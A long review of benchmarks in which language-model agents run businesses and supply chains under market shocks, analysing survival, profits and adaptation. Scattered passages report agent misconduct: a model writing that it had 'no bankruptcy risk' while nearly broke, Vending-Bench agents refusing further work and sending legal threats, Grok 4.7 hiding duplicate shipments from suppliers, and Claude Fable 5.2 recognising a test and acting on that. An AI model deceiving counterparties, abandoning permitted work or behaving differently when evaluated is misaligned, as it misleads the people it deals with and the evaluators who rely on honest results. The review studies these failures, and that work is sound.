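In one run, Grok 4.1 Fast was late to notice that it was running out of cash. In month 31 it had $14.2 million left after losing $7.4 million in a month, which at that rate would last less than two months. It wrote that its cash would last more than a year and that there was "no bankruptcy risk". It asked for $20 million in month 32, and by month 33 it had $683,000 and was asking for a loan, which the simulator rejected because the first request was still pending. A running summary used as memory helped another version of the agent see the danger by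 month 29, but that version still failed to raise the money it needed. It entered 18 as the amount when it meant $18 million, then kept submitting new requests, which the simulator refused because the first was still pending.

The study set out mainly to test a remedy called a procedural graph, a written map of which step should follow which, with notes on when to take each step and what to avoid. At each decision, a second call to the model turns the relevant part of the map into advice. Under the EnterpriseArena map, for example, the agent should decide on financing only after forecasting how long its cash will last.

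The advice raised survival from 6% to 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 44% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 26% to 40% for Grok 4.1 Fast. With 50 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain is very unlikely to be luck, but the other two could be. Gemini 3.5 Flash still never survived, although it lasted seven months longer on average. Lu and colleagues attribute the gains largely to earlier fundraising. The timing matters more than the total raised, since Sonnet raised $22 million less with the advice and survived more often.

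They then had a model improve the map over ten rounds by comparing failed runs with successful ones. One agent went from surviving none of its 20 test runs without the map to surviving 17 of 20 with the final version. The first round made the agent check its cash and forecast how long it would last before deciding on financing. This raised survival in the validation runs from 0% to 45%, the largest jump of any round. The second round had the agent reuse its saved notes, which raised survival to 80%.

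This is encouraging because it suggests that much of the passivity comes from the lack of a routine, not from an inability to understand the accounts. It is weaker evidence of robustness to an unfamiliar change, because the model revised the map using runs from the same simulator that later tested it. The map could therefore be suited to downturns of that timing and severity. Moving the crises to other months, or cutting off funding before repayments fall, would show how much of the 85% survival rate carries over to different downturns.

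## CEO-Bench: a simulated startup in a market that keeps changing

Haozhe Chen, Karthik Narasimhan and Zhuang Liu of Princeton University released *CEO-Bench* in June 2026. Its simulated market changes in several ways at once. The researchers also ran a version without the most disruptive of those changes, so CEO-Bench comes closer than EnterpriseArena to having a no-shift control. They contrast CEO-Bench with Vending-Bench, a vending-machine simulation whose environment they call largely stable.

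Two unrelated benchmarks have almost the same name as Princeton's CEO-Bench, and their scores are not comparable with its scores. Weichsel (2026) announced one for the company Turing, and *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presented the other.

### The company and its customers

The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells subscription software, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. The agent is scored on the company's final cash. The company cannot raise outside money, so, unlike the lender in EnterpriseArena, it has to build any reserve from its own earnings.

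The agent writes Python code that calls 34 tools and searches a company database of 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for product development and customer support, rents computing capacity and negotiates with large customers. It can take any number of steps in each simulated week. When a new week begins, the harness clears the agent's history, leaving only its instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit.

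The market has 26 groups of customers, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. It never sees what customers want. A customer will subscribe to a plan only if the price is within budget and

perceived quality ≥ required quality at that price

Required quality rises with the price and varies from customer to customer. Perceived quality depends on the product, outages, slow support and advertisements inside the software. The agent has to infer both from sign-ups, cancellations, support tickets and posts on a simulated social network.

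Suppose a customer requires a quality of 50 at $25 a month and NovaMind delivers 53. If a rival launches a better product and the requirement rises to 55, the customer will cancel at the next renewal unless NovaMind improves its product or lowers its price.

### Which changes are sudden

*CEO-Bench* emphasizes three sources of change: drifting preferences, economic cycles and competitors' launches. Its appendix also describes temporary surges in demand.

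| Change | Speed | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer preferences | Gradual | Lasting | Price sensitivity and expected quality drift at different rates in different groups |
| Economy | Gradual, with noise | Cyclical | Changes the flow of new customers, what they will pay and how fast large deals close |
| Competitors' launches | Sudden | Lasting | Raise the quality that all customers require |
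| Demand surges | Sudden | Temporary | Multiply the number of potential customers |

Once a minimum time has passed since the last launch, another can come on any day. The daily chance is lower early in the run than later, and launches also tend to get bigger. The size of a launch is

B = max(S, u × H)

where S is a random shock, H is the general product improvement that NovaMind has made and competitors have not yet matched, and u is a random fraction, between 0.2 and 0.5 in the standard setting. If u × H is the larger of the two, competitors have copied that much of NovaMind's lead.

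Suppose NovaMind builds a 10-point lead through general development and then stops. If copying is always the larger term, the lead shrinks to 6.5 points on average after one launch, 4.2 after two and 2.7 after three. So the agent helps cause the shocks it faces, as in the Lucas critique. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder to copy, so they hold their value longer.

Even a sudden launch shows up gradually in the company's accounts, because customers reconsider their subscriptions only on billing days, about once a month. A jump in what they require therefore leads to several weeks of cancellations, and an agent that watches only its cash could easily mistake it for slow drift. The agent also learns about changes in the economy late, because it sees only past averages of a hidden economic index.

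CEO-Bench is thus a good test of how agents cope with repeated increases in customers' demands, but a weaker test of how they cope with a collapse like the one in the Cambridge car game, because nothing in it suddenly removes most of the market.

### Results, and why earlier reports differ

In the latest version of *CEO-Bench*, Claude Fable 5's best run ended with $12.6 million. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were the only other models to finish above the $1 million they started with. A rule-based baseline with fixed prices made $15.8 million, more than any model.

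Each model's figure comes from the best of its three runs, which overstates how well inconsistent models usually do. Even the strongest models did not make a profit consistently. In an earlier set of results covering ten models, about two-thirds of the 30 runs ended in bankruptcy. GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two.

The Decoder's article on earlier results, *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, gives a different ranking, with three models above the baseline.

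| Player | Best final cash, earlier results ($m) | Best final cash, latest version ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.2 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not listed | Between 1 and 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.8 | Between 1 and 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.3 | Not among those above 1 |
| Rule-based baseline | 15.8 | 15.8 |

The paper does not explain the fall. Fable 5's earlier score was not entirely its own. The Decoder reports that one of its runs ended because the model refused to continue, and that some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8. But this cannot explain why Opus 4.8's own best result fell by at least $12 million.

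The baseline, whose score did not change, never uses promotions, market research, social media or negotiations with large customers. A change to any of those parts of the simulator could therefore have cut the models' profits without affecting the baseline. A change to the harness would also be consistent with the results. Chance is possible too, since GPT-5.5's runs varied widely, but it is less likely to explain why several top scores fell together. The latest figures are the ones to use, but the size of the revision is a reason not to rely heavily on any exact score.

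There appear to be no public CEO-Bench scores for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The nearest evidence is from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models run businesses with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these two models and Gemini 4 Neon lost money in all 15 businesses they ran. At 77 hours, the test was too short to show much about how well they adapt to change.

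### How a strategy that hardly adapts can win

The winning rule sells to one of the 26 customer groups. It keeps the prices of its three plans at $12, $25 and $55. It spends $6,000 a day on development for that group, $200 a day on general development and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising. It stops all this spending if cash falls to $100,000. Otherwise, it adjusts only computing capacity and support, based on the number of users and how much they use the product.

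This strategy is risky for a company with no customers. Without revenue, cash would fall from $1 million to the $100,000 floor in about 130 days, even before computing costs. But the strategy suits this market well because launches always push customers' requirements in the same direction, so a company that keeps improving its product is preparing for the next launch even if it didn't notice the last one.

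The simulator also rewards steady spending. The daily gain in quality from targeted development is proportional to ln(1 + x/5,000), where x is the day's spending in dollars, so each extra dollar spent on the same day adds less quality. Spending $12,000 every other day costs the same as spending $6,000 every day but produces about 22% less improvement. An agent that repeatedly cuts and restores its development budget therefore gains less quality, even if its average spending is right.

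The rule is also well defended against copying, since 97% of its development money goes to targeted improvements. In the earlier results, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 spent almost 90% of theirs that way, Kimi K2.6 spent 10%, and the other models averaged 43%.

However, the baseline had two advantages that no agent had, one of which was hindsight. The researchers tried 24 strategies, covering every combination of two price lists, two choices of customers, three levels of spending and two cash floors. They ran each strategy for the full 500 days on random seed 42, the same seed the models played on, and reported the best. If the 24 strategies and a model's three runs differed only by luck, one of the strategies would have the best result 89% of the time.

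The rule's other advantage is that it uses the simulator's own table, which agents can't see, to put its advertising in the most effective channel. This matters because agents were bad at finding that channel. In the earlier results, most models put less than 20% of their advertising money into the best of five channels, which is worse than choosing at random.

The baseline therefore shows that a simple, profitable strategy existed, but not that someone could have identified it on day one or that fixed rules generally cope better with change. The paper reports that the higher cash floor made no difference to the winner on this seed, but gives no results for the strategies with other prices, customers or spending, or for the winner on a new seed. A fairer comparison would choose the rule on some seeds, test it on others and require it to learn which advertising works.

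*CEO-Bench* puts the upper limit on earnings at roughly $2.2 billion, about 140 times what the baseline rule earned. That estimate is very loose, since it assumes that every customer group signs up and stays, then cuts the total by about half to allow for delays and other friction. Still, a strategy that ignores 25 of 26 customer groups must miss a lot of potential earnings, and an agent that adapted well should be able to beat it.

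### Cutting costs after a setback

Claude Opus 4.7 responded to setbacks by repeatedly cutting spending to preserve cash. Unlike a passive agent, it kept acting, but each action made the business smaller. In the earlier results, the cuts kept it solvent in all three runs, but the best run ended with only $390,000, or 39% of the starting money.

Cutting development is tempting because it saves money immediately and loses subscribers only later. Suppose NovaMind has 40,000 subscribers paying $12 a month and saves $180,000 a month by stopping its $6,000-a-day development program. Suppose also that competitors keep improving, so the cut causes an additional 15% of the remaining subscribers to leave each month.

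| Month after the cut | Saved so far ($000) | Revenue lost so far ($000) | Net effect ($000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 72 | +108 |
| 2 | 360 | 205 | +155 |
| 3 | 540 | 390 | +150 |
| 4 | 720 | 620 | +100 |
| 5 | 900 | 887 | +13 |
| 6 | 1,080 | 1,186 | −106 |

The company is better off for five months, so an agent that checked its cash every week would have good reason to think the cut had worked. By the time the total turns negative, more than 60% of the subscribers have left. Losses can be worse in the actual simulator, because unhappy customers who cancel also damage the company's reputation and make new customers harder to win. Falling revenue then looks to the agent like another setback that requires further cuts.

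Opus 4.8 tried many approaches early on and attracted more customers than Fable 5, but it became more passive once it had built up cash. In its notes from the earlier results, it described a shift to harvesting, meaning it cut expenses and collected what income it could. It had no customers left by the middle of the simulation.

Some of this is a sensible response to the scoring, which counts cash and gives no value to a business that is still running. Development spending in the last weeks can't pay for itself before day 500, and in the example above, a company with less than five months left would be right to cut back. But halfway through the run, Opus 4.8 still had about eight months in which customers could have paid it, so the scoring doesn't fully justify its retreat.

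Fable 5 kept revising its strategy until late in the run and held on to a smaller group of customers throughout. In its best run, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as it paid for development and advertising, then fell sharply and recovered several more times before reaching $12.6 million. Opus 4.7 might well have stopped investing in response to the early fall.

These descriptions come mostly from each model's best run, so they may not be stable traits. The models' behavior also depends on the harness. When the researchers moved Opus 4.7 into Claude Code and GPT-5.5 into Codex, both commercial coding tools, the models took far fewer actions and earned less. The researchers suspect this happened because the tools' instructions were written for software development.

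### Forecasting and planning

Each week the agent had to predict its cash four weeks ahead. In the earlier results, Opus 4.8 had the smallest percentage error, and the stronger models were more accurate than the rest. The comparison covers only forecasts from the first four weeks, when most companies were still in business. This avoids comparing survivors with failures, but those weeks are too early to show whether a model can forecast well after several market changes. Forecasting is also easier for an agent that does little, since a company that spends a fixed amount and sells nothing has very predictable cash.

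*CEO-Bench* measures contingency planning by counting how often a model used the word "if". Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 used it more than the others, and their notes contain real contingency plans, with a response prepared for each of several outcomes. The measure is crude because "if" is also a Python keyword, and it is unclear whether the count excludes code.

CEO-Bench measured speed of adaptation as the time between the first competitor launch and the first appearance of the word "competitor" in the agent's files. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were the quickest. Opus 4.7 still lost most of its money, even though it noticed the competition early. Singh and colleagues found a similar gap in their altered computer tasks, where some models recognized a change much more often than they revised their strategy.

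All these measures compare a few successful models with the average of the others. The successful models probably do many things better, so the results can't show that forecasting or planning caused the higher profits. An experiment could test this by giving a weaker model accurate forecasts or requiring it to write a contingency plan each week.

### What removing the competitor proves

The researchers also varied the strength of the competition. In one variant competitors copied a smaller fraction of NovaMind's improvements, in another they launched products without copying, and in a third there were no competitors. Weaker competition made the task easier, and removing it made the task much easier. *CEO-Bench* concludes that the changing environment is a crucial part of the difficulty.

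The agents' higher earnings without competitor launches don't show that they were bad at adapting. Launches only ever raise customers' requirements, so removing them makes the market steadier and customers easier to satisfy. Even a perfectly adaptable manager would earn more without competitors.

Separating the effect of a high standard from the effect of changes in it requires a control that is equally demanding but constant. Suppose launches raise the average customer's requirement in steps from 50 to 60, averaging 55 over the run. The researchers could instead hold it at 55 from the first day. If agents did just as badly in this control, the high standard would be the problem, but if they did much better, the changes would be the problem.

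Running the baseline without competitors would also show, from how much it improves, roughly how much competition lowers any player's results. Telling the agent about each launch as it happens would show how much of the loss comes from failing to notice launches.

In the ablation, removing the competitors made the task much easier, even though preferences and the economy apparently kept changing. Those gradual changes, at the strength used here, were therefore probably not the main obstacle.

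Another test in the paper suggests that many models struggle even without much change. In the earlier results, the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the agents to maximize cash. Only GPT-5.5 made a profit, although there was little to adapt to, because competitors launch products less often early in a run. An agent that saw no profitable opportunity could have kept nearly all of its $1 million by spending very little, though 50 days is a short time to recover an investment, as Fable 5's early losses show. I think ordinary weaknesses in running the business, such as advertising in the wrong places, explain much of the poor performance on CEO-Bench, and that its results are only moderate evidence about how well agents adapt.

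## Simulated and real shops: what agents do after a setback

Several tests put agents in charge of a small business, such as a vending machine or a coffee roastery, and surprise them with late deliveries, dishonest suppliers or new tariffs. None of these tests includes a controlled regime change. Many of the surprises are brief or follow from rules that hold from the first day, and nobody has published matching runs without the surprises. The tests can therefore show how an agent behaves after a setback, but not how much of its loss the setback caused.

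### Derailment after a misread delivery

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which the company Andon Labs released in February 2025, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine that costs $2 a day to operate. The agent finds suppliers, orders by email and sets prices, and a second agent fills the machine on its instructions. Backlund and Petersson generally ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, against $844 for the one person who tried the task, but the model sold nothing in its worst run.

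Most failures began when an agent assumed that goods would be there on the morning of the expected delivery date given in the supplier's confirmation email, although they could arrive later that day. When the agent told the second agent to fill the machine, the second agent reported an error because the goods were not in storage. The models treated this error as a crisis, although checking again later would have solved the problem.

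Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage only once, before the goods came, and concluded that its supplier had taken the payment and sent nothing. It emailed the supplier every day, shortened its deadline for legal action from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

In its shortest run, Sonnet made the same mistake about a delivery and also treated ten days without sales as the condition for business failure, when the actual condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, and when the $2 fee was still charged, it wrote a cybercrime report addressed to the FBI. It had $476 left but refused to do any more work. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing commands as ordinary text instead of calling the tools. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money.

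These are extreme cases of overreaction and passivity, but the rules of the simulation had not changed. The fee was a standing cost, and Sonnet found it suspicious only because it thought it had shut the company down. The agents formed false beliefs about their situation and acted on them for weeks without checking them.

In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered by re-examining evidence it already had. It had declared its business a failure by message 245 and then did little of use for some 800 messages. It then noticed that the supplier's delivery email, which it had already seen, was dated after its attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

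### Memory length as a cause

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input length could not fully explain why sales stopped. The harness limited each model's memory to the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, although the model could also save notes. Across nine models, the correlation between the day this memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.167, and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

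The correlation is weak evidence because it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling 86 days before its memory filled. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and worst results are identical, so it may have contributed only one run. Even the higher correlation does not prove that full memory caused sales to stop, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day will both fill its memory and stop selling later, whatever the reason its sales stop.

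Backlund and Petersson tested the effect of memory size directly by giving GPT-4o mini memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger memories did worse. This is evidence against the idea that the agents failed because they forgot too much, but the experiment covered only one weak model, and results varied widely between runs. Regmi and colleagues likewise found that changing the agents' memory in their simulated town mattered less than changing the model.

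### Suppliers that cheat or go bankrupt

Vending-Bench 2 lasts a full simulated year and adds more realistic setbacks. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists adversarial suppliers, delayed or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the bank balance at the end of the year.

Scores have risen a great deal. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) adds scores of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times GPT-6 Astra's result.

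The spread of the scores suggests that total collapse has become rarer. GPT-6 Astra's average has a margin of plus or minus $1,074. If even one of its five runs had ended near the starting $500, the margin would exceed $3,000 on any usual definition. So GPT-6 Astra probably had no run like Sonnet's 18-day one, even though its suppliers were harder to deal with. The year-end balance doesn't show whether it recovered well from setbacks or read its delivery emails correctly in the first place.

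Agents also respond to favorable surprises. Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments from its suppliers. Hiding them raises an agent's score, but a real company that did the same would risk losing the supplier.

A more recent result shows another problem with staged surprises, which is that the agent may realise it is being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, Claude Fable 5.2 knew that it was in a test. It correctly recalled from the Vending-Bench paper that the simulator gives every product a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed out on wholesale prices, and it ranked 12th.

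It is unclear whether the suspicion caused the small orders. Either way, the model's reaction to the bankruptcy is poor evidence of what it would do if a real supplier failed. The suspicion had some basis, because the published description of the test mentions that suppliers may cheat or go out of business. A model that has read such a description has been warned of the shock, and advance warning was what helped agents most in Singh and colleagues' altered computer tasks.

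### Tariffs, rumors and unsold stock

Business Arena, which a team at Alibaba released in August 2026, contains more events that resemble regime changes. An agent starts with $80,000 and runs a shop that sells to businesses in several countries. The market includes 965 supplier offers based on real Alibaba.com listings, and tariff shocks modeled on past changes in US-China trade. Demand, supplier costs, shipping and legal requirements can also change. An episode lasts 30 simulated days, which represent a year of seasons and festivals.

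Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average final net worth of $188,488, about nine times the $20,856 average of MiniMax M2.5, which came last. About half of all runs lost money, and only four models kept their starting capital in every run. The best strategy designed by people made $436,195 in the same market. It used only information available to the agents and kept updating its demand estimates as sales came in. Even so, people who can refine a strategy for a simulator have an advantage over an agent that is new to the market.

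Business Arena also traces each gain or loss to the actions that produced it. In one comparison, two models faced the same tariff shock. Gemini 3.5 Flash looked up the new tariff, paused sales to the United States, and reopened them on terms that made the buyer pay the tariff. The resulting order earned $2,136. MiniMax M2.5 reopened sales without looking up the new rate and lost $34 on its order.

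The two orders are examples of good and bad responses, but they don't show how common either is. MiniMax M2.5 also left shipping and tariffs out of its minimum price and charged the same price in every country, which would lose money even under steady tariffs. In one run, it sold 98 of 142 orders below their full cost. Much of its trouble therefore came from bad pricing, which the tariff shock exposed.

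GPT-5.5 provided the clearest example of recovery. By day 19 of one run, it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock, including two products that hardly anyone was buying. It stopped its own automated trading script, sold off the slow stock, paused advertising, and raised prices enough to cover its costs. GPT-5.5 had caused the shortage itself by buying too much, so the run shows that it could correct its own mistake but doesn't show whether it could cope with a new market. By contrast, GPT-5.4, acting as finance chief in EnterpriseArena, kept choosing to pass even after it nearly ran out of money.

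Pan and colleagues also compared fixed policies that handled one part of the business well, neglected it or misused it. The figures below give final net worth in thousands of dollars, relative to whichever did better of neglect and misuse.

| Part of the business | Competent policy | Neglect | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market events | Checks the evidence first: +6.6 | Ignores events: −17.3 | Follows every rumor: 0 |
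| Tariffs | Chooses markets by tariff: +25.9 | Doesn't choose actively: 0 | Sells to the US regardless: −3.7 |
| Pricing | Covers full costs: +50.3 | Prices near cost: −58.1 | Extreme markup: 0 |
| Choice of products | Follows demand: +63.6 | Buys blindly in bulk: −14.6 | Buys only cheap goods: 0 |

Some early signs of market events are false, so an agent can react too much or too little. Following every rumor cost about $7,000 compared with checking the evidence, while ignoring events cost about $24,000. Overreacting therefore cost less here, but that depends on how many rumors are true and how much it costs to act on them.

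Pricing mattered far more than either, with a $108,000 gap between the best and worst policies. A model can therefore rank highly in Business Arena without following events closely. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first but scored 10% on "world checks", a measure that appears to count how often an agent looked at market news. GPT-5.6 Sol, also among the leaders, scored 87%.

These comparisons change the policy but keep the same events, so they don't include a control run without the shift. Business Arena would allow a sharper test, because it can save the complete state of a run, including the agent's context and files, and start several continuations from that point. Researchers could start different models in the same shop on the morning after a tariff shock. That would separate how well a model responds to the shock from how well it prepared, which the Cambridge car game could not do.

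### Planning without acting

An agent can stop working even without a setback. In CoffeeBench, a simulated coffee market from Sakana AI and the accounting firm KPMG AZSA, two farmers, two roasters and two retailers trade with one another for 90 days. The model under test runs one roaster, and another language model runs each of the other five firms. Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues (2026) gave each model they tested three runs and scored it on net income.

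GPT-5.5 earned the most in the first version, an average of $3,109. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost $630 and spent about 40 of the 90 days only waiting for the next day. In its three runs, its long idle spells began on days 26, 66 and 25 and lasted until the end. On day 26 of one run, it had $13,225 in cash and fresh coffee in stock. It wrote that the business was running smoothly and that it would carry out its strategy for the remaining 64 days. It then stopped trading and answering messages.

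Sugiura and colleagues call this "idle-drift", a state in which an agent keeps producing coherent plans while repeatedly choosing to wait. No shock triggered it. In two of the three runs, it lasted through a festival on days 40 to 53, when demand for coffee surged. The model had mentioned the coming holiday in its day 26 note. An agent in this state would presumably also miss a sudden change in the market, but an evaluator who began testing on day 40 would wrongly attribute its inaction to the change.

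The cause is unknown. Sugiura and colleagues suggest that the long record of past events may have altered the model's behavior, or that the model was limiting its token use. They had also switched off or minimized the models' reasoning to save time and money. Results from a later version of CoffeeBench, with newer models and different settings, suggest that reducing reasoning may affect performance. Claude Haiku 5.5 earned an average of $5,040 at its highest reasoning effort and lost $543 at its lowest, when it took 209 actions per run instead of 772. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro earned more at low effort than at high effort, so more reasoning does not reliably improve results.

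Financial pressure may also affect how agents behave. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee from Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

The later CoffeeBench also adds a supply shock. Bad weather cuts farm output to 40% of normal for seven days and raises the farmers' costs by half. The agents get three days' notice, and conditions return to normal after the shock, so a roaster can get through it by stocking up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most over the whole period, $15,925 on average. A rule-based roaster that sent no messages and never changed its strategy earned $3,163, more than three of the eight models, though its results varied widely. Because the 90-day and 30-day runs both include the shock, these totals can't show which models handled it well.

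### Fifteen real businesses in 77 hours

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five of the 15 loss-making businesses in Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench (MMM-Bench), from December 2026. The models came up with the business ideas themselves, including same-day printing of funeral programs.

According to Andon Labs' list of each business's sales and losses, Claude's five made 11 sales and lost $1,013 in total, Gemini's made one sale and lost $1,282, and GPT-6.2 Astra's made no sales and lost $447. An agent that did nothing would have ranked first by profit, because over three days profit depended mostly on how little each agent spent.

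In a real market, unlike in any of the simulators, customers may not want the product at any price. Vending-Bench uses a formula that guarantees some demand for sensibly priced goods, and an agent that knows the formula can exploit it. An agent selling same-day funeral programs in a real market can't look up the demand in a paper. It also has less reason to suspect that a supplier's failure or an angry customer is part of a test.

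But 77 hours is too short for a regime to form, let alone change. Ten of the 15 businesses never made a sale, so they had no successful routine for a shock to make obsolete. The busiest made only four sales, or about 1.2 a day. If sales came at random at that rate, more than a quarter of days would have none, so neither the agent nor an observer could tell a collapse in demand from an ordinary day without sales.

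Longer real-world runs are possible. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, from June 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, roughly nine times as long. A single shop still has no control. Andon Labs could get closer to one by running many shops until their sales settled, then comparing those hit by a price rise or a supplier's failure with similar shops that were not.

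## Supply chains hit by a plant fire, a storm warning or a jump in demand

In a supply chain, each company's orders are its supplier's demand, so one company's overreaction to a shock becomes a new shock for its supplier, whereas a shop that misjudges a shock mainly hurts itself. Researchers have put language-model agents in charge of simulated supply chains and tested them with a rise in demand, a plant fire or a typhoon forecast. Several of these experiments include a control run with no shift, which the shop simulations lacked.

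### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

The Beer Game is a decades-old management exercise in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the factory player decides how many cases of beer to produce, and the others decide how many to order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The players can't talk to each other, and goods arrive weeks after a player orders them. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, each case ordered but not yet supplied costs $1 a week, and the team tries to keep the chain's total cost low.

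In the standard game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 a week from then on. This is a small, lasting regime change, but it usually makes orders swing more and more at each step up the chain. The growth of these swings is the bullwhip effect, which *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) describes as a ripple in demand becoming "a tidal wave of panic-ordering". Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, measure it with the bullwhip ratio:

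bullwhip ratio of company k = Var(orders placed by company k) / Var(orders placed by company k − 1)

Both variances cover the weeks of one game, and "company 0" stands for the customers. A ratio above 1 means the company amplifies the swings it receives.

Suppose each company wants enough stock to last two weeks if orders stay at the level of the latest one it received. It counts goods on the way as stock and subtracts orders it has not yet filled. To keep the example short, we assume orders reach the supplier immediately.

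| Week | Customers buy | Retailer orders | Wholesaler orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 8–10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In week 5 the retailer orders 8 cases to replace what it sold and 8 more because two weeks' stock is now 16 cases instead of 8. The wholesaler assumes the retailer will keep ordering 16. It orders 16 to replace what the retailer took and 24 more to raise its stock from 8 to 32. A week later the retailer orders only 8, and the wholesaler has so much on the way that it orders nothing for two weeks.

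Over the ten weeks, the variance of weekly orders is 3.84 for customers, 12.16 for the retailer and 121.6 for the wholesaler, which gives bullwhip ratios of 3.2 for the retailer and 10 for the wholesaler. Under the same rule, the distributor would order 112 cases in week 5 and the factory would start producing 328, in response to customers buying four more cases a week. If the wholesaler could see customers' purchases and based its target on them, it would order 24 cases in week 5 and 8 a week afterwards, and its ratio would fall to 2.6.

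People often make things worse by forgetting goods that are already on the way. If a company is 10 cases short and orders 10 every week until the first delivery arrives three weeks later, it ends up with three times what it needed.

In *AIM-Bench*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in all five language models they tested, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. Giving the agents information about their partners reduced it considerably, although GPT-4o then tended to copy its partners' orders.

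### Cheaper than students, but erratic

Long and colleagues let four copies of the same model play the standard game and compared them with student teams at Georgia Tech. In the best setup, where the agents knew current customer demand and had a spending limit, their costs over 20 weeks were 80% below the students' average. The main text attributes this result to Qwen-3 4B, but the detailed results list Qwen2.5 3B Instruct; both are very small models.

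The students' average is easy to beat because a few teams did very badly. Across the eleven teams counted, the average cost was $3,207 but the median was $1,735. The agents' $652 was 62% below the median but only slightly better than the best team's $696. GPT-5 mini without any help cost $2,142, a third less than the students' average but more than their median. Long and colleagues don't compare the agents with a simple ordering rule, so the results don't show whether the job needed a language model.

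The larger problem is reliability. Each row below covers 30 runs of 25 weeks with the same demand.

| Model | Average cost ($) | Highest cost ($) | Standard deviation, share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending limit | about 1,240 | about 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen-3 4B after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

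Long and colleagues call the underlying pattern "agent bullwhip". It is the variation in a company's order in a given week, such as week 15, across many runs of the same game, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns variation from week to week within one game. If the variation between runs increases further up the chain, or from week to week at the same company, the chain is amplifying the agents' own inconsistency. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders in week 15 hardly differed between runs, while the factory's differed widely.

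Much of the erratic ordering is not a response to the jump in demand. When Long and colleagues held demand at 4 cases throughout, which amounts to a no-shift control, orders still varied a lot between runs, especially upstream. They report orders but not costs for this control, so it remains unknown how much the jump itself added to costs.

### Voting, spending limits and further training

A common way to make a language model more consistent is to ask it the same question many times and use the most frequent answer. Long and colleagues tried this with 10 and 100 answers per order, and the runs still varied widely. They conclude that the model has no stable ordering policy and repeats errors such as overreacting to unfilled orders.

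That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that made exactly the same errors every time would produce identical runs. The result of the vote must also vary between runs. For example, if a model answers "10" 52% of the time and "20" 48% of the time, a vote of 100 answers still picks 20 in about 35% of runs. Those runs have different stocks from the others, so the agents face different decisions the following week.

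The chain amplifies whatever inconsistency is left. In Long and colleagues' simplified mathematical model, each company adds some randomness of its own and multiplies the variance of the orders it receives by at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of demand the company wants to cover and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 4 and λ = 0.2, Γ is about 3.3. If all four companies are equally inconsistent, the variance of the factory's orders is then at least 50 times the retailer's. Voting might halve each company's randomness, but the factory would still be 50 times as erratic as the retailer.

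Letting several copies of a model discuss each order is no more dependable. *EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of building an agent in a version of the Beer Game where the agent ran only the retailer and fixed equations ran the other companies. Discussion had the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 and the highest with GPT-4.1.

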